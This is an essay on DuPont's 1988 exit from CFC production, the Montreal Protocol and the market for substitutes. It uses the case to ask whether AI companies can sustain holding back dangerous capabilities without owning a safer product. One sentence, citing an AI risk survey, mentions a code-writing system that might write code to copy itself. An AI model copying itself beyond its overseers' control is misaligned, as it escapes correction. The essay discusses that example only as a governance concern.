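# When a firm that gives up a hazardous product owns its replacement: DuPont, CFCs and restraint in AI

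## CFCs, the ozone treaty and the claim about restraint

On 24 March 1988 the American chemical company DuPont, the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), said that it would stop making them. These gases cooled refrigerators and car air conditioners and were damaging the ozone layer. The Los Angeles Times, in *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, put DuPont's CFC sales at $600 million a year, about a quarter of world supply. It described the decision as a sharp reversal, since the company's chairman had refused to halt production three weeks earlier. DuPont gave new measurements of ozone loss as its reason. Its statement set "an orderly transition to the total phase-out" as a goal but gave no date. Joseph Glas, who ran the division that made Freon, DuPont's brand of CFC, gave the date as the turn of the century in *Du Pont's position on CFCs*.

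DuPont left the CFC business and went on to sell replacements, and the two facts may be connected. A firm that gives up a product usually loses its customers to a rival, but DuPont could hope to sell its customers a substitute. If that is why DuPont kept to its decision, the case suggests that for an AI company to hold back dangerous abilities, it would need a safer product of its own.

### The gases and the treaty

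Early refrigerators used toxic gases (ammonia, methyl chloride or sulphur dioxide), and in the 1920s methyl chloride leaks killed people. Frigidaire, General Motors and DuPont worked together to find a safer refrigerant. Elkins, in *CFCs and their substitutes in stratospheric ozone depletion*, a page of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, credits Thomas Midgley of General Motors with first making CFCs in 1928, though newspapers in 1988 credited DuPont with the invention. The new gases were nonflammable and nontoxic. Manufacturers used them in spray cans, to blow foam and to clean circuit boards, and at the peak producers sold more than a million tonnes a year.

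The same inertness does the harm. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks a CFC molecule apart (CFC-12, a common refrigerant, lasts about 100 years), so the gas has time to drift up into the stratosphere, where most of the planet's ozone sits and absorbs ultraviolet light. Up there ultraviolet light splits the molecule and frees its chlorine. In its simplest form the reaction that follows has two steps:

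Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone, passes it to a free oxygen atom, and is left unchanged. Because it acts as a catalyst, a single chlorine atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules before another reaction binds it. Less ozone lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, which causes more skin cancer and cataracts. Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, chemists at the University of California, proposed the mechanism in 1974. In 1985 the British researcher Joe Farman and his colleagues described the "ozone hole" that opens over Antarctica each spring.

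The search for CFC replacements produced three families of fluorine-based chemicals. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) contain hydrogen, which lets them break down lower in the atmosphere. They still contain chlorine, so they deplete ozone, though less than CFCs do. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) have no chlorine and do almost no damage to the ozone layer, but they are strong greenhouse gases. Hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), the newest family, warm the climate far less than HFCs do. *Twenty Questions and Answers About the Ozone Layer* (Salawitch, McBride and colleagues, 2023) describes industry's move from CFCs to HCFCs and then to HFCs, which governments agreed to cut in the 2016 Kigali Amendment to protect the climate. Replacing one hazard with a substitute that turns out to carry another is usually called "regrettable substitution".

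The treaty came before DuPont's announcement. On 16 September 1987, 24 states and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol, whose text Britain's Foreign and Commonwealth Office printed as *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The treaty covered five CFCs and three halons, gases used to fight fires. Its limits apply to potential ozone damage, so each country multiplies its tonnage of each substance by an "ozone depleting potential" (1.0 for CFC-12, 0.6 for CFC-115) and adds up the results. It does this separately for production and for consumption, which the text defines as production plus imports minus exports. For CFCs, both totals had to stay at or below their 1986 level from mid-1989, then at most 80% of it from July 1993 and 50% from July 1998. Developing countries that used little could wait ten years longer.

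Half of the 1986 level was therefore still legal under the original text. But the parties could make deeper cuts without a new treaty. From 1990 onward, after a scientific and economic review, a two-thirds majority could vote for cuts that bound everyone. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993), the parties agreed in London in June 1990 to end CFC production by 2000, and in Copenhagen in November 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1 January 1996. Developing countries had extra time, so lawful production continued until 2010.

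Article 4 restricted trade with countries that had not joined the treaty. Within a year of the treaty's entry into force, members had to ban imports of the controlled substances from non-members. A ban on imported goods containing the substances was to follow, and members agreed to consider one on goods made with the substances but not containing them. From 1993 a member could no longer subtract exports to non-members when calculating its consumption, so CFCs shipped to a non-member counted against the exporting country's allowance. Members also had to discourage the sale of CFC technology to non-members, except technology that helped develop alternatives.

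These measures affect whether one firm's decision to stop can last. Leakage occurs when rivals supply the hazardous product that one firm has given up, so the hazard remains and only that firm loses. A binding rule, meaning a law or treaty that limits the product for rivals too, reduces leakage. Dugoua (2023) argues in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* that the trade restrictions reduced leakage by making it unattractive for countries to stay outside the treaty and carry on with CFCs, and by putting competing producers on a level footing. DuPont had made a similar point in a September 1986 position statement, writing that only cooperation among countries would be effective.

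A rule of this kind can also profit the firms it regulates. Economists use the term "regulatory rent" for the extra profit a firm earns because a rule limits supply or shuts out competitors. The treaty capped CFCs, which tends to raise their price. Its 1987 list left out HCFCs and HFCs, so firms that could make those in volume had a growing market that the treaty did not cap.

### The claim in a strong and a weak form

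Restraint here means a firm's decision not to make, sell or release something hazardous that it could profit from. It is commercially stable if the firm would not gain by abandoning it, given what its rivals and customers do. A substitute does the same job for the customer with less of the hazard. An owned substitute is one whose profits go mainly to the restraining firm, through patents, know-how or scale. Two days after DuPont's announcement, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* that appliance makers were "pinning" their hopes for a new refrigerant on DuPont, which is a strong sign that DuPont would own the substitute.

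The strong form of the claim is that restraint lasts only if the restraining firm owns and profits from the substitute. Without one, on this view, the firm or its successors will sooner or later return to the hazardous product. Ownership is necessary in this form of the claim but not sufficient, since a firm can own a good replacement and keep selling the hazardous product beside it because the old plant is paid for and the old product has better margins. The weak form is that, of two firms in otherwise similar positions, the one that owns a substitute is more likely to stay out of the hazardous business.

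A single firm would refute the strong form of the claim if it gave up a hazardous product, had nothing of its own to sell in its place, could have gone back at a profit, and still stayed out for years. The idea that ownership is sufficient would fail if a firm owned the replacement but kept selling the hazardous product or went back to it. No single case could refute the weak form, but it would fail if owners of substitutes went back about as often as other firms do, or if something else caused both ownership and lasting restraint, such as a law that created the market for the substitute and closed the market for the hazardous product. This may be true of CFCs, since Dugoua finds that patents on the substitutes increased sharply only after the treaty.

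A fair test of the claim must avoid two mistakes. The first is to count a good reputation or an avoided lawsuit as "profits". Every firm that holds back gets something of that sort, so no case could count against the claim. The second is to count years in which the law left the firm no choice, and excluding those years shortens DuPont's record. DuPont's target for giving up CFCs was the turn of the century. The parties to the treaty adopted the same target 27 months after DuPont's announcement, and Congress put it into American law that November. Before then, what DuPont had offered beyond its legal duty was to give up the half of production that the 1987 text would have let it keep. DuPont gained its own substitute and came under a binding rule at about the same time, so the outcome fits the strong claim no better than it fits the view that the rule alone caused it. Only cases in which a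 firm had one without the other can separate the two explanations.

The weak form resembles a proposal in the literature on chemicals. Maxwell (1997), writing on CFCs in *Business Strategy and the Environment*, called for more attention to ways of getting "potential industry winners" to support environmental measures. No one seems to have published an argument for the strong form as applied to AI. It is an attractive hypothesis because it would replace a vague hope about corporate conscience with a question about firms' product lines.

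### What it means for an AI developer to hold back

An AI company can restrain itself at several points. It can decide not to train a system, train it but not release it, release it only to a few customers, or sell it after removing or blocking one of its abilities. A company that withholds a finished system loses sales but can still use it for its own research, while a company that never trains the system loses that internal use too.

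Removing a dangerous ability may not be the cheapest option for an AI developer. The leading products are general-purpose models, sold for many tasks at once, whose useful and dangerous abilities largely overlap. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a survey from the French Center for AI Safety, gives the example of a system that writes better code but might also write code to copy itself. DuPont could close a CFC plant without making its other products worse, but an AI developer may be unable to remove a dangerous ability without making the rest of its model worse.

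Competitors make all of this more expensive. Grey and Segerie describe how one company cuts its safety testing to release sooner. This improves its expected market position and worsens its competitors' positions, so they cut their testing too. The companies end up in roughly the same relative positions, with less safety than any of them would have chosen. Free-riding adds to the problem, since a company gains when its competitors pay for precautions and would rather not pay itself. A company that holds back a capability faces the same incentives with more at stake, because customers who want the capability can buy it elsewhere, which is another case of leakage.

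Grey and Segerie also ask why drug companies, which compete just as hard, seldom race to the bottom on safety. They point to regulators who demand trials before approval, to liability, and to doctors and patients who prefer proven medicines. None of these depends on a drug company owning a safer alternative to the drug it is holding back. This shows how much a binding rule can restrain companies by itself, but it does not refute the strong claim, since a drug company waiting for approval cannot legally sell the drug.

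An AI equivalent of the HCFC would presumably be either a narrow system or a verified one. A narrow system is built for one domain, such as reading medical scans, and lacks the broad abilities of a general-purpose model. A verified system comes with a machine-checked proof that it meets a stated specification. The ozone analogy depends on whether either does the same job for the customer as the system it would replace, which is a hard question.

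### How writers on AI governance use the ozone treaty

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, come closest to the argument about substitutes. They propose a single international institution with the sole right to develop advanced AI, and a moratorium everywhere else on training runs above a set amount of computing power. Narrow systems for work like medical imaging or fraud detection would be unaffected. They cite the world's move from CFCs to "the safer HFC technology" under the Montreal Protocol as a precedent. This simplifies the history, since HCFCs came first and HFCs are now restricted too.

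Hausenloy and colleagues' economic argument, though, runs against the strong claim. They expect safer designs to carry a "safety tax", a loss of ability or commercial appeal, and they say that competition would favour the unsafe ones. Their other example is unleaded petrol, which in their account was the weaker product until policy restricted the leaded kind. So the substitute wins because the rule comes first. The consortium, rather than any private firm, would hold the advanced systems and share the gains among its member states.

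Grey and Segerie list the existence of identifiable alternative technologies as a condition of the Montreal Protocol's success. The strong claim adds that it mattered who owned those alternatives, which is not part of their condition. A reader can accept that the treaty needed alternatives to exist and still doubt that it mattered whether DuPont, a competitor or nobody in particular profited from them.

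*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses CFCs as an example of harm to people who had no part in making or selling the refrigerators, and gives the energy use of data centres as the AI parallel. Its argument does not depend on substitutes. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews a proposal that resembles the treaty's trade measures. An international body would certify countries against safety standards, and certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with the rest. The proposal's stated models, however, are the bodies that manage internet addresses and technical standards.

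Proposals for governing AI draw more on arms control than on the ozone treaty. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) takes its principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists arms control agreements as a common inspiration, along with the international bodies for civil aviation, climate science and particle physics. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites the Montreal Protocol, but alongside the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and New START. Arms treaties mostly limit what governments hold, so they offer little guidance on what a company should sell to customers who still need what a restricted product did.

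## How DuPont went from opposing controls to ending CFC production

DuPont resisted controls on CFCs from 1974 until September 1986, when it came out in favour of a worldwide limit. In March 1988 it said it would stop making CFCs. The company, its rivals and later scholars have explained the change differently. The dates help to test their explanations, because a motive that DuPont already had in 1984, when it still opposed controls, cannot by itself explain what it did in 1986 or 1988.

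### The pledge and the aerosol ban

In the early 1970s James Lovelock, a British scientist who had invented an instrument for measuring traces of CFCs, calculated that nearly all the CFCs released until then, around a billion pounds, were still in the atmosphere. Rowland and Molina wanted to know what effect they would have there, and published their theory in 1974.

DuPont responded by promising Congress that it would stop production if "credible scientific data" showed a threat to health. In newspaper advertisements in 1975, its chairman said it would do so if there was "reputable evidence" of such a threat. DuPont specified no level of ozone loss and no outside judge, so it could decide for itself when the evidence was good enough. Linden (1993), in the magazine article *How the world waited too long to rescue the shield*, thought that the company set a very high standard of evidence.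 As late as 1982, a DuPont scientist was still arguing in print that CFCs were short-lived, although company scientists later acknowledged that researchers had largely settled that question in the 1970s.

Meanwhile, DuPont and other producers put $3–5 million into academic research on the theory and asked Congress and the regulators to wait two or three years for the results, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a history of DuPont's strategy written with help from company officials. A DuPont spokesman warned that industries tied to CFCs added more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed more than 200,000 people.

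Irving Shapiro, a lawyer who became chairman in 1974, thought the chemical industry harmed itself by fighting every environmental law, and under him DuPont helped Congress draft the Toxic Substances Control Act. He was less accommodating about CFCs. According to *Du Pont*, a hostile account of the company's conduct, DuPont's chairman told a trade magazine in July 1975 that the ozone theory was "a science fiction tale" and "utter nonsense". If the quotation is accurate, he said this in the same year as the advertisements.

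Customers began dropping CFCs before the law required it. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using them as propellants in its spray cans. Other consumer brands followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Oregon banned CFC aerosols, New York required labels on them, and in 1978 federal regulators ended most use of CFCs in aerosols across the country. DuPont did not have time to bring a less damaging propellant to market before it lost these buyers. A spokesman complained that the schedule "leaves us without a short-term replacement for aerosol products".

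European governments rejected the American approach, and producers such as ICI in Britain and Atochem in France went on selling CFCs for spray cans. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that American manufacturers lost 20% of the global market because of the ban. The rule closed the American aerosol market to foreign suppliers too, so the loss came from a fall in demand at home that European producers did not face in their own markets. American producers had more plant than they could use and could not raise their prices, which stayed flat in real terms for more than a decade.

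### A large share of a poor business

DuPont had a large share of the CFC market but earned little from it. In the mid-1970s it had more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. In 1985 it held about half of the American market and 27% of the world market, and it was the only major producer with a significant position in the United States, Europe and Japan. That reach was hard to copy because CFCs were expensive to ship relative to their price, so producers had to build plants near their customers.

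DuPont's after-tax operating income from CFCs was only 1.6% of CFC sales from 1974 to 1979 and about 3% in the early 1980s. CFCs brought in $600 million a year, about 2% of the company's revenue, so a 3% margin would be about $18 million a year. DuPont responded to the low returns by cutting costs, aiming to become the lowest-cost producer in the United States.

DuPont's thin margins were mainly on CFC-11 and CFC-12, the old standard gases, which it had to sell to large customers at substantial discounts. Maxwell and Briscoe call CFC-113, a solvent for cleaning circuit boards, the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business, and demand for it was growing fast in the 1980s. Low profits would therefore have given DuPont less reason to stop making CFC-113 than the other two.

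### The alliance and the "mature" market

In 1980, after the National Academy of Sciences had predicted an eventual ozone loss of 16%, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending controls beyond aerosols and in time banning CFCs altogether. In response, DuPont helped organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which, unusually for a trade association, included both the makers of a product and its buyers. Linden explains that the manufacturers realised small refrigeration businesses in every congressional district would sway lawmakers more than a few large chemical companies could. Senator John Chafee remembered "a parade of CFC users" who came to tell him what he was about to do to them.

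Linden partly credits the Alliance for the collapse of congressional support for further limits. Maxwell and Briscoe doubt that the industry still needed a lobby, because the public had lost interest once CFCs were out of American spray cans. Their view is plausible, since the National Academy also cut its estimate of ozone loss to 2–4% in reports of 1982 and 1983, and Anne Burford, who ran the EPA in the early Reagan years, regarded ozone depletion as an unsubstantiated scare story. With no new rule in prospect, DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes. Richard Heckert, who later became chairman, wrote that substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

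One section of the Academy's 1983 update suggested that ozone loss might be milder than feared if CFC production stayed flat, so estimates of the damage depended partly on whether the market was growing. DuPont's spokesmen repeatedly said at meetings that the market was "mature", and Robert Watson, an atmospheric specialist at NASA, believed them. In 1984 the chemist Ralph Cicerone told an audience at Columbia University that the market was expanding, and he had figures from the EPA and the RAND Corporation. Donald Strobach, a DuPont manager who advised the Alliance on science, told him that the figures were scandalously wrong.

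Cicerone was right. Production was rising by roughly 7% a year, and in March 1986 EPA officials confronted the industry with three independent studies that all projected further growth without regulation. DuPont officials have insisted that they did not know before then that production was growing. A company manager told Linden that output looked flat if one smoothed the figures for 1980 to 1983, a period that includes the deep recession of 1982. This defence has some merit for the years up to 1983, when world production was still below its 1974 peak, but it is weak for 1984 and 1985, because DuPont had helped set up the industry's system for reporting production. Watson later said of the industry's assurances that "they were stating lies".

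### The turn of 1986

Scientists had expected the ozone layer to thin slowly over many decades, so the size of the loss over Antarctica, which Farman's team published in 1985, surprised them. They did not yet agree on whether industrial chlorine or some natural process caused it, but the finding had a political effect anyway. In the spring of 1986 environmental groups called for immediate cuts, and Lee Thomas, the new head of the EPA, said society could no longer risk experimenting with the atmosphere. His officials were saying publicly that only an immediate 85% cut in production would stop chlorine from building up.

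In June 1986 Joseph Steed, the environmental manager of DuPont's Freon division, and Mack McFarland, an atmospheric scientist the company had hired a few years earlier, reviewed the science again. They used models much like those in a 1985 World Meteorological Organization report, but assumed that production would rise. Almost every scenario then showed a significant loss of ozone. They concluded that production should not rise above its existing level, and senior management agreed. The chemistry was not new, but DuPont now accepted that the market was growing.

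DuPont waited for the Alliance to announce a change of position before publishing its own in late September 1986. Glas, who signed the statement, conceded that world production was back at its mid-1970s level and reported that all the models now predicted significant ozone loss if emissions rose to three to five times the current rate. He still saw no immediate hazard, and pointed to measurements that showed "no persistent change in total global atmospheric ozone over the last 20 years". But DuPont argued that the uncertainties might take decades to resolve and that it would be "prudent to limit worldwide emissions" in the meantime. It asked for a protocol under the Vienna Convention, the United Nations framework agreement on the ozone layer.

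Glas added that substitutes could reach the market in volume in about five years, given an incentive. One of them, CFC-22, was already in large-scale production. The industry later renamed it HCFC-22, and Multinational Monitor (1990) attacked such renaming as a play on words that let companies keep selling ozone-depleting chemicals.

In 1986 DuPont was asking for a ceiling on CFCs, which was much weaker than a ban. The EPA and environmental groups wanted to end CFC use within a decade, while DuPont officials preferred to take 20 to 30 years. Even so, the request split the industry. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, writes that DuPont "single-handedly destroyed" the producers' united front, and that many observers suspected it of betting on its own ability to make the replacements. European producers similarly suspected that DuPont had made a technical breakthrough.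 They accepted only limits that left room for some growth, and Atochem opposed the treaty until the negotiations ended.

DuPont supported the Montreal treaty once American officials could assure it that the terms would give European producers no competitive advantage. In December 1987 the EPA proposed domestic rules that matched the treaty, the Los Angeles Times reported in *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*. At the start of 1988, DuPont had roughly the limit on foreign competitors and the matching American rules that it had asked for.

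### Thirty-one days in 1988

The evidence against CFCs had grown stronger by then. In the autumn of 1987, instruments aboard aircraft over Antarctica had detected chlorine monoxide, a product of the reaction that destroys ozone. According to *Additional Dates of Interest*, a university chronology, a scientific conference confirmed the findings in November, and American lawmakers called that month for new negotiations to strengthen the treaty.

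On 22 February 1988 Senators Robert Stafford, Max Baucus and Dave Durenberger wrote to DuPont, challenging it to keep its 1970s pledge. Heckert, by then chairman, answered on 4 March. As the Los Angeles Times reported in *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*, he repeated the pledge but declined to act on it, because "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". The Antarctic findings were several months old by then. A defender of DuPont could reply that the findings concerned one region, and that no one had yet shown ozone loss over populated countries.

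On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists that NASA had assembled, reported such a loss. Ozone over the northern hemisphere had fallen by 1.7 to 3%, and by as much as 6% in winter. The standard models had predicted losses of this kind only for the future. Heckert had refused the senators eleven days earlier. One of his own scientists, McFarland, was the panel's only member from industry, but Maxwell and Briscoe do not say whether McFarland had warned him what the panel would report.

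Once the study was public, McFarland and Steed told the director of the Freon division that restoring the stratosphere would require nearly ending CFC production. Senior management accepted their recommendation in less than a week, and DuPont announced its decision on 24 March. The Los Angeles Times reported that, by DuPont's own analysis, the Montreal treaty would let the rate of ozone destruction more than double over the next century, even if it took full effect in five years instead of ten.

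Public relations also played a part. DuPont's vice-president for external affairs, whom Maxwell and Briscoe name only as Malloy, argued to colleagues that if DuPont did not publicly leave the business, other producers would, and that DuPont should go first and take most of the credit. Company officials denied that the senators' letter had influenced them. However, when they called on several senators on the day of the announcement, they left out Stafford, who had instigated the letter, even though Heckert addressed his formal reply to him.

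David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, called DuPont's decision "a late conversion". Mike Harris of ICI was less impressed, and said it had long been clear that CFCs would eventually disappear. Customers owned billions of dollars' worth of equipment that ran on CFCs and worried about who would supply them. The EPA first called for a complete phaseout on 27 September 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times in *The Nation* (1988), six months after DuPont did.

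### Seven more years of production

DuPont kept making CFCs until 1995. In October 1991, after United Nations bodies reported that ozone was disappearing faster than expected, DuPont moved its deadline for ending production forward to 1996 (Los Angeles Times, 1991). That year its executives also urged the EPA to speed up the official timetable. In the mid-1990s, DuPont reported that it had cut its production for sale by 75% since 1986 and that for four years it had made less than the treaty allowed.

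DuPont planned to stop making CFCs at the end of 1994, a year before the American deadline. That would have been restraint in the strict sense, since it could still have sold them legally and at rising prices. But in 1993, according to the Los Angeles Times in *Deep-Sixing CFCs*, Clinton administration officials persuaded the company to continue through 1995. They feared a shortage because some 90 million cars on American roads still had air conditioners that used CFCs.

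Environmental groups, including Greenpeace, criticised the extension as another broken commitment. DuPont had given them some grounds for this in its 1992 environmental report, where it said that ending CFC manufacture "would have no meaningful impact on our financial results" and that it continued because governments and customers needed the supply. Both statements may be true. But if leaving early would have cost DuPont almost nothing, its willingness to do so is weak evidence of how it would behave when restraint was expensive.

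### Profit, and the patents that had not just expired

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont backed international controls because it expected to earn more from the substitutes. CFC-11 and CFC-12 were commodities that several large firms could make. The substitutes needed difficult chemical engineering and plants that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which would keep small producers out. They were expected to sell for 5 to 10 times the price of CFC-11 and CFC-12, so a seller could match its old revenue with a tenth to a fifth of the old volume. Production costs would also be higher, but Maxwell and Briscoe expected margins to rise because fewer firms would compete.

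Customers could afford the higher prices of the substitutes because refrigerant is a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. But they would not choose to pay those prices while cheap CFCs were on sale, so the new market depended on a rule restricting CFCs. Once the rule existed, DuPont was open about its commercial hopes. In September 1988, the Los Angeles Times article *Du Pont Taking Steps to Protect Endangered Ozone* described the company as hoping to beat its competitors to "huge new markets".

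This explains well why DuPont could accept the end of CFCs, but the evidence that it motivated DuPont in 1986 is weaker. Maxwell and Briscoe do not say who made the price projection or when, and they cite no internal forecast. They infer the motive from the structure of the market and from what DuPont officials understood about it, and they describe the company's progress on substitutes at that point as limited. DuPont had also known of possible replacements since the late 1970s, when CFCs already earned it very little, yet it spent the next several years opposing the rules that would have created a market for them. If the prospect of more expensive substitutes had been enough, DuPont should have welcomed the EPA's 1980 proposal to phase out CFCs.

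The CFC patents expired in the 1940s, some forty years before DuPont changed its position. This rules out a cruder version of the profit story, in which DuPont turned against CFCs because its patents had just run out and it wanted something new to patent. General Motors did receive an American patent on Freon as a refrigerant as late as 1935, according to Salem Press, a reference publisher, but American patents then lasted seventeen years from the date of grant, so that one would have lapsed in 1952. DuPont officials also told Maxwell and Briscoe that patent expiry had no influence on them. Their denial would be weak evidence on its own, since they had an interest in making it, but the dates support it. DuPont may well have wanted patents on the substitutes, even without a recent loss of patents on CFCs.

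### The fear of rules that bound only Americans

The aerosol ban had shown DuPont that a purely American rule could hurt an American producer. From 1980 to 1986 the company insisted that any further controls be international, and in its 1986 statement it gave "trade and economic equity questions" as one reason for countries to cooperate. That summer Steed and Kevin Fay, the director of the Alliance, believed that strict domestic regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted decisively. Maxwell and Briscoe write that DuPont officials favoured a diluted international agreement over a tougher American law in the treaty negotiations.

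A comparison with Europe supports this explanation. Maxwell and Briscoe say that DuPont and the European producers shared the same long-term interest in substitutes. If that interest had been decisive, ICI and Atochem should also have changed course in 1986, but they held out for continued growth. They had no equivalent of the EPA threatening to act against them alone. The comparison is imperfect because they also still had their aerosol customers, and so had less reason to be dissatisfied with CFCs. Still, it suggests that the hope of selling replacements was not enough to move a producer that faced no threat of regulation at home.

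Fear of American rules does less to explain DuPont's decision in March 1988. The United States had signed the treaty, the Senate had approved it, and the EPA's proposed rules went no further than the treaty did. Bills before Congress would have gone further, but they were already pending when Heckert refused the senators' request, so they don't easily explain the change. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont officials immediately recognised that the panel's findings would speed up the official timetable. If so, the company voluntarily gave up a product it expected to lose by law.

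### The science

DuPont said it had followed the evidence. Dwight Bedsole, a company spokesman, told Congress that no one had discussed the decision's financial effect "one time" in the week it was made. Heckert recalled that the company had refused to act on speculation but that "as soon as hard evidence did appear, we didn't hesitate to act".

DuPont's claim that it acted on the science has more support from the events of March 1988 than sceptics tend to allow. DuPont's margins and the expected price of substitutes did not change between Heckert's refusal and his reversal. The panel's report was new, and it contradicted the measurements Glas had relied on in 1986. The company's claim is weaker over a longer period. Bedsole's testimony covers a single week, and by then management had been preparing to move to substitutes for nearly two years. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that the report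 hastened a phaseout that DuPont had in effect begun in 1986. The company also showed little interest in evidence when Cicerone presented his production figures in 1984.

Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, offers a different kind of scientific explanation, crediting an "epistemic community", an international network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic policymakers who gathered information, passed it to governments and manufacturers and helped them form policy. He drew on more than 35 interviews in the United States, Britain, France and Kenya. He considers the network's influence on the American government and DuPont its most important achievement, because their change of position altered the choices open to everyone else. McFarland's seat on the Ozone Trends Panel was one way such influence could reach DuPont's management.

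Haas's network is hard to separate from the threat of regulation, though. *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a list of its members, includes Rowland, Molina, Cicerone, Watson and Farman, but also John Negroponte and Richard Benedick, the State Department officials responsible for the American position on the treaty. When people like these persuaded DuPont, they brought both evidence and the prospect of regulation.

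The business school INSEAD still teaches the decision as an open question. Its case study for managers, *DuPont's Choice* (2026), includes the question of why DuPont did not act in the early 1970s. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that the treaty needed political pressure, scientific knowledge and economic incentives together. One company's history cannot prove that, but their conclusion fits DuPont's inaction in the early 1980s, when only the economic incentive was in place.

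## Whether DuPont had the substitute before the treaty

The profit explanation of DuPont's change assumes that the company had a substitute for CFCs to sell. Its European rivals suspected this in 1986, and several later writers have taken it for granted. But a company might be said to have a substitute when its chemists know that a molecule would work as a refrigerant, when it can make that molecule in bulk, prove it safe and sell it at a price customers will pay, or when its managers expect to sell more of it than their rivals, whether or not anyone can make it yet. DuPont knew of a molecule that would work by about 1980 but did not sell its main replacement until about 1991. It came to expect a large share of the market at some point between those dates.

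### What DuPont's chemists knew

There were few candidates to replace CFCs. A substitute had to evaporate and condense much like the original, which meant a molecule of similar structure with less chlorine. Replacing one of the two chlorine atoms in CFC-12 with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, and replacing both gives HFC-32. Dugoua writes that everyone in the field knew the answer lay among the HCFCs and HFCs, and that the first patents on such compounds date from the 1930s. Home air conditioners already ran on HCFC-22.

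DuPont had also done its own research, but Maxwell and Briscoe report that all the replacements its scientists had identified by the late 1970s proved too toxic or too costly. A history of Freon in the German refrigeration magazine Die Kälte, which relies on the memories of DuPont managers, says that the company had picked out eight preferred compounds and stopped work in 1980 because customers were not interested. Other producers gave up at about the same time because they expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign of a rule that would make anyone pay the difference.

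According to Die Kälte, when DuPont resumed the work it offered its earlier findings, including the list of eight compounds, to other producers to speed things up. The magazine's account is admiring, and the claim flatters DuPont. If it is accurate, though, it is hard to reconcile with the European suspicion of a secret breakthrough, at least about the choice of molecules. DuPont could share the names of the compounds because the difficult and valuable part was learning to make them cheaply.

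### What DuPont spent

Published figures for DuPont's early research spending differ by a factor of about four. Falkner, citing the chemical trade press of 1988 and 1989, writes that DuPont spent some $70 million on substitutes in the second half of the 1970s. Other figures put the spending at $3–4 million a year, or $15–20 million over five years. Falkner does not say what his total includes, and it may cover pilot equipment and toxicity tests that a narrower count leaves out, but that is a guess. His trade press sources also date from a time when DuPont wanted customers to believe it was ahead.

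The timing of DuPont's research spending is less disputed. The company spent nothing on substitutes in the early 1980s and about $5 million when it revived the programme around 1986. That was less than 1% of its yearly CFC sales, and less than half the share of sales that the company as a whole spent on research. After the treaty the budget rose to over $30 million in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989, which Falkner calls the largest research effort of any producer. Some of the money came from CFC profits. The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes* quoted an analyst who said that these profits were 50% higher in 1987 than in 1986, and reported that DuPont had promised most of them to research on alternatives.

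In its annual report for 1993, DuPont claimed to have invested more than $500 million in developing a full line of alternatives. This sum probably includes factories, so it is not directly comparable with the research budgets, but it gives a sense of how much work remained in 1980. American consumer prices roughly doubled between the late 1970s and the late 1980s. Even if we double Falkner's $70 million to account for this, the early work comes to little more than a quarter of the later total. On the lower figures, it comes to less than a tenth.

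### HFC-134a, from test compound to product

DuPont's main hope was HFC-134a, which could replace CFC-12 in refrigerators and car air conditioners. Two days after DuPont announced that it would leave the CFC business, company officials told the Los Angeles Times that alternatives for refrigeration were at least five years away. HFC-134a still had to pass health and environmental tests. "It looks good and we're optimistic," said Joseph Steed of the Freon division, but he said there were no guarantees, because a slight change in such a compound could make it far more toxic. DuPont had recently learned this from a replacement for its CFC cleaning solvent, which proved highly toxic to laboratory animals before its two-year test was over.

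Anthony Vogelsberg, who managed environmental matters for DuPont's fluorochemicals during the treaty talks, told Die Kälte that a new chemical usually takes 15 to 20 years to develop, test and bring to market. The tests also needed large amounts of compounds that no factory yet produced, so DuPont built a pilot line for HFC-134a, which made several hundred tonnes before commercial production began. To save time, the CFC producers shared the cost of safety testing. In December 1987 they set up a joint toxicity programme with a budget of $21 million, and a few months later they added a second programme to study what the new compounds would do in the environment. Thirteen producers from around the world were founding members.

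In September 1988 DuPont said that it would begin commercial production in 1990 at Corpus Christi, Texas, the Los Angeles Times reported. Falkner notes that the trade had not expected commercial quantities from anyone before 1993. In 1989 DuPont said that it would start by the end of 1990, several months ahead of ICI. The American trade paper ACHR News reports that DuPont researchers had filed 20 patents on HFC refrigerants by the end of 1989. DuPont announced its new refrigerants under the name Suva in January 1991, according to *Du Pont Unveils Ozone-Saving Refrigerants* (Los Angeles Times, 1991). Die Kälte also dates commercial production of HFC-134a to 1991. DuPont's 1993 report said that its HFC-134a plant at Corpus Christi was the largest in the world and had started up "last fall".

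DuPont may not have been the first to manufacture HFC-134a. A promotional profile in Industry Today of the company that bought ICI's refrigerant business in 2001 says ICI was first. That is weak evidence, but DuPont itself had forecast that the two firms would be only months apart. If DuPont had held a finished technology in 1986, its lead should have been longer.
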